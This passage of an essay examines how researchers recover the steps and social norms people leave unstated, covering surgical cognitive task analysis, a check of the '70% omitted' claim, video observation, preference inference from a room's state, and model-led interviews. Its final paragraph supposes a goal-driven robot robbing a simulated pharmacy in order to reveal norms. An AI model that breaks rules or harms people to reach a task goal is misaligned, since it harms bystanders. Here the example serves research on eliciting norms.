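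Sullivan and colleagues attributed the omissions to practice, which makes a skill so automatic that experts have "literally lost access" to parts of it. Their results count against a strong version of this explanation, because the checklist came from interviews with the same three surgeons, who could state the missing steps when asked the right question. The surgeons may have left steps out because they needed a reminder, assumed that the trainees knew them, or were busy with the patient. They had been told to be thorough, which makes deliberate simplification less likely, but as the captions showed, a general request for more detail does not produce every kind of detail.

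*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) separated teaching from interviewing more clearly. Three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers drew up a standard list of 46 items with the help of three more surgeons. The experts covered about 40% of the list while teaching, and 44% when they described the operation without prompting at the start of the interview. The interviewer's questions raised this to 66%, an average of 11 more items, but a typical expert's account still left out a third of the list.

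### Checking the 70% figure

People who write about cognitive task analysis often state that experts leave out about 70% of what they know about a task. Richard Clark, an educational psychologist who has worked on many of these studies, wrote in his conference slides *Recent Neuroscience and Cognitive Research Findings on Cyber Learning* (Clark, 2010) that top experts provide "only 30% of information about how they perform tasks". Clark does not name a study there to support this. Other writing on the method credits the figure to *Instructional implications of cognitive task analysis as a method* (Feldon and Clark, 2006), a book chapter on making experts' reports of their own work more accurate. The surgical studies described here came after that chapter, so they can't be the source of the figure, but they can be used to test it.

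In a third surgical study, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. The four who described it from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

| Study | Actions omitted | Decisions omitted |
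|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues (colonoscopy) | 39–54% | 57–75% |
| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (cricothyrotomy) | 51% | 73% |
| Clark and colleagues (artery shunt) | – | nearly 70% |

The figure is about right for decisions and too high for actions, but it would be too low for explanations of how to carry out an action, which the cricothyrotomy experts left out 87% of the time. Outside surgery, Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, found that people designing research studies and evaluating the results did not report at least 48% of the steps they had taken. This result comes closest to measuring how often people mention their steps, because it is based on what they did rather than on a checklist of what they should do.

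Other 70% figures in the same literature may explain part of the confusion. Clark also states in the slides that interviewing three or four experts "increases knowledge to 70%", which is the share recovered, not lost. Clark and colleagues reported that cognitive task analysis was about 70% more complete and accurate than unaided recall. Only one surgeon in their study had the full interview, so that comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the surgeon.

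These percentages are not a reliable guide to how much people omit when describing a bath, because the surgical studies involved a few experts each and the tasks were difficult. An expert who teaches badly may leave out a judgement that the trainee could not guess, while a person describing a bath mostly leaves out what everyone knows. In both cases, though, people can know a step, try to be thorough and still fail to state it.

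Prompting can also produce wrong answers. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is*, Feldon (2010) found that researchers' explanations of how they had solved problems were largely inaccurate, and more often so when the thinking was abstract. People who never noticed what they did have to infer it. This may not matter for a script, since a passenger who says "I must have undone my seat belt" has supplied the missing step even if she doesn't remember doing it. It matters more for a decision, because the reason she infers may not be the one she acted on.

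Interviewers can reintroduce reporting bias through their choice of which events to ask about. In the critical decision method, an established technique, they ask experts to recall a critical incident, which is the sort of event the experts would have talked about anyway. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* describes interviews with anaesthesia staff that avoided this. The researchers used earlier observations to chart complex but everyday situations in the operating room, then asked the experts to reflect on them.

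The larger obstacle is the amount of work required. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing one procedure. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviews that typically involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months. Its questions cover errors that the experts have seen or made, which could help recover norms, since an error often shows what someone should have done. Few people would pay for this much work to study an activity like buying groceries.

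### Watching instead of asking

A camera records a step whether or not anyone thinks it worth mentioning. It would show an airline passenger unfastening her seat belt, which the stories about flying left out. A fixed camera in a pharmacy would show that customers stand back from the counter, and how often. Researchers would then know both the number of occasions and the number of times a step occurred, and could calculate mention rates by comparing the recordings with what the same people wrote.

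A recording can reveal unstated steps only if it shows real behaviour. Puig and colleagues generated their videos by running programs, so the videos cannot contain a step that the programs lack. Photographs and clips that people choose to take have their own bias, because people seldom film routine events such as waiting for a prescription. Kamath and colleagues noticed that their images seldom contained more than two of any object, and called for research on reporting bias in pictures as well as in text.

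Video also doesn't show why people do what they do. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) notes that trainees who learn a complex skill only by copying an expert typically can't transfer it to new situations, because they haven't learned the reasons for the actions or how to recognize the conditions that call for them. Similarly, a system that only watched video of pharmacy customers could not tell whether someone standing back from the counter was being courteous or just fidgeting.

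Sullivan and colleagues dealt with this by basing an interview on the video. The recording shows what the surgeon did, including movements she would not have thought to mention, and the interviewer can then ask why she did it. Researchers could also record someone's bus ride and interview them about it in the same way.

Watching also requires someone to be present during the activity. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed learning from what people leave behind. They were concerned with robots that follow their instructions exactly and ignore everything else. People forget to state many preferences because their surroundings already satisfy those preferences. For the same reason, the state of a room contains evidence about what its occupants want.

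In the paper's main example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way, and its instructions mention only the destination. A person has been using the room for some time without breaking the vase. If she did not care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should go around it too.

The reasoning is Bayesian. The program considers different preferences that the person might have. For each one, it works out how likely she would have been to leave the room as the robot finds it, adding up all the ways she could have behaved beforehand:

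P(preferences | room) ∝ P(preferences) × Σ P(past behaviour | preferences)

The sum covers every course of behaviour that would leave the room as it is now. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone who does not care about the vase has a 50% chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room, and that someone who does care never breaks it. After five crossings, the chance that the vase is intact is 1/32 if she does not care and 1 if she does. A robot that initially thought the two equally likely and finds the vase intact should be about 97% sure that she cares.

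If the vase stood in a far corner, it would be intact either way. The ratio would be 1 to 1, and the robot's estimate would stay at 50%. Shah and colleagues acknowledged this limit of the method, since an orderly room reveals a preference only where satisfying it took some effort.

This limit matters for norms. Medicine still sitting within reach of a pharmacy's customers is evidence that they don't help themselves to it, even though no customer writes "I didn't steal anything". But standing back from the counter and keeping one's voice down leave no trace. The untouched medicine also doesn't show why people left it alone. They may think theft is wrong, fear the pharmacist, or have no use for somebody else's tablets.

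Shah and colleagues tested their idea in small simulated worlds. They gave the program a list in advance of features that might matter, such as whether a vase was broken, and the program inferred which of them people cared about. It could not have discovered a feature missing from the list.

### Letting a model ask the questions

Interviews are expensive partly because interviewers must be paid. An AI model can ask hundreds of dull questions without tiring, and researchers have begun to use AI to help with cognitive task analysis. A model trained on airline safety instructions could ask about the seat belt even though the storytellers forgot it. It could also ask what happened between each pair of neighbouring steps in an event sequence description.

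The tests in *τ-Rec-Books* and *ReqElicitGym* showed that models don't yet do this reliably on their own and can miss a whole topic, such as visual style. People seldom mention a topic that the questioner never raises. Similarly, in the result for captions, people asked about position and number said nothing about time.

These tests used simulated users whose hidden requirements the researchers had written down beforehand. This makes scoring easy, but it excludes requirements the researchers did not think of. To find out whether a model can recover the missing steps of a script, researchers would have to film people during an activity, have a model interview them about it, and count how many of the filmed steps the interview brought out. The same study could compare the model with a human interviewer.

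Questions generated by a model can also suggest their own answers. A customer asked "Did you stand back while the person ahead was being served?" may say yes because it is obviously the polite answer. "Where were you while the person ahead was at the counter?" is less likely to suggest an answer, but a model has to treat customers' positions as relevant to generate it.

### Gaps that nobody suspects

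Most of these methods depend on someone suspecting what is missing. Kamath and colleagues elicited negation and time because they already knew captions lacked them. Whoever chose the blocks for VirtualHome determined which actions people could express. A breaching exercise tests only a rule that someone has thought of. *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy*, a study of kidney surgery, acknowledges that cognitive task analysis may miss information that surgeons need but have learned to manage without, because they may no longer be aware of the need.

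General questions can help because an interviewer can ask what must be true before a step can start without knowing the answer. "What happened between sitting in your seat and walking off the plane?" could prompt someone to mention the seat belt without the interviewer naming it. But the person answering still decides what is worth including, and may leave the seat belt out.

Methods that involve the physical world can also reveal mistakes that nobody predicted. If a robot tries to leave its seat with the belt fastened, the belt will hold it back. The same will happen to a person who agrees to do only what someone else's written instructions state, if they leave out unfastening the belt. Both tests reveal missing steps and some missing background conditions, but few missing norms, because breaking a norm seldom stops the activity.

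Video shows people visibly following norms, but it doesn't show which of their regular behaviours are obligatory. Researchers could list everything that nearly all customers do in the recordings, then ask other people, for each behaviour, whether anyone would have a right to complain if a customer didn't do it. The answer should be yes for standing back from the counter and no for shifting from foot to foot. Because the questions would come from the recordings, only the person deciding what counts as a separate behaviour would have to suspect a norm in advance.

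Recordings of ordinary customers won't contain acts that never happen. To find these, researchers could have a program search a simulated pharmacy for the fastest way to get the medicine, and then show people what it did. Riedl and Harrison expected a robot with no guidance to rob the pharmacy, and anyone who watched it do so could immediately state the norm it broke. The search would turn up violations that save time, such as theft and cutting in line, but would be unlikely to turn up ones that don't, such as licking the counter.
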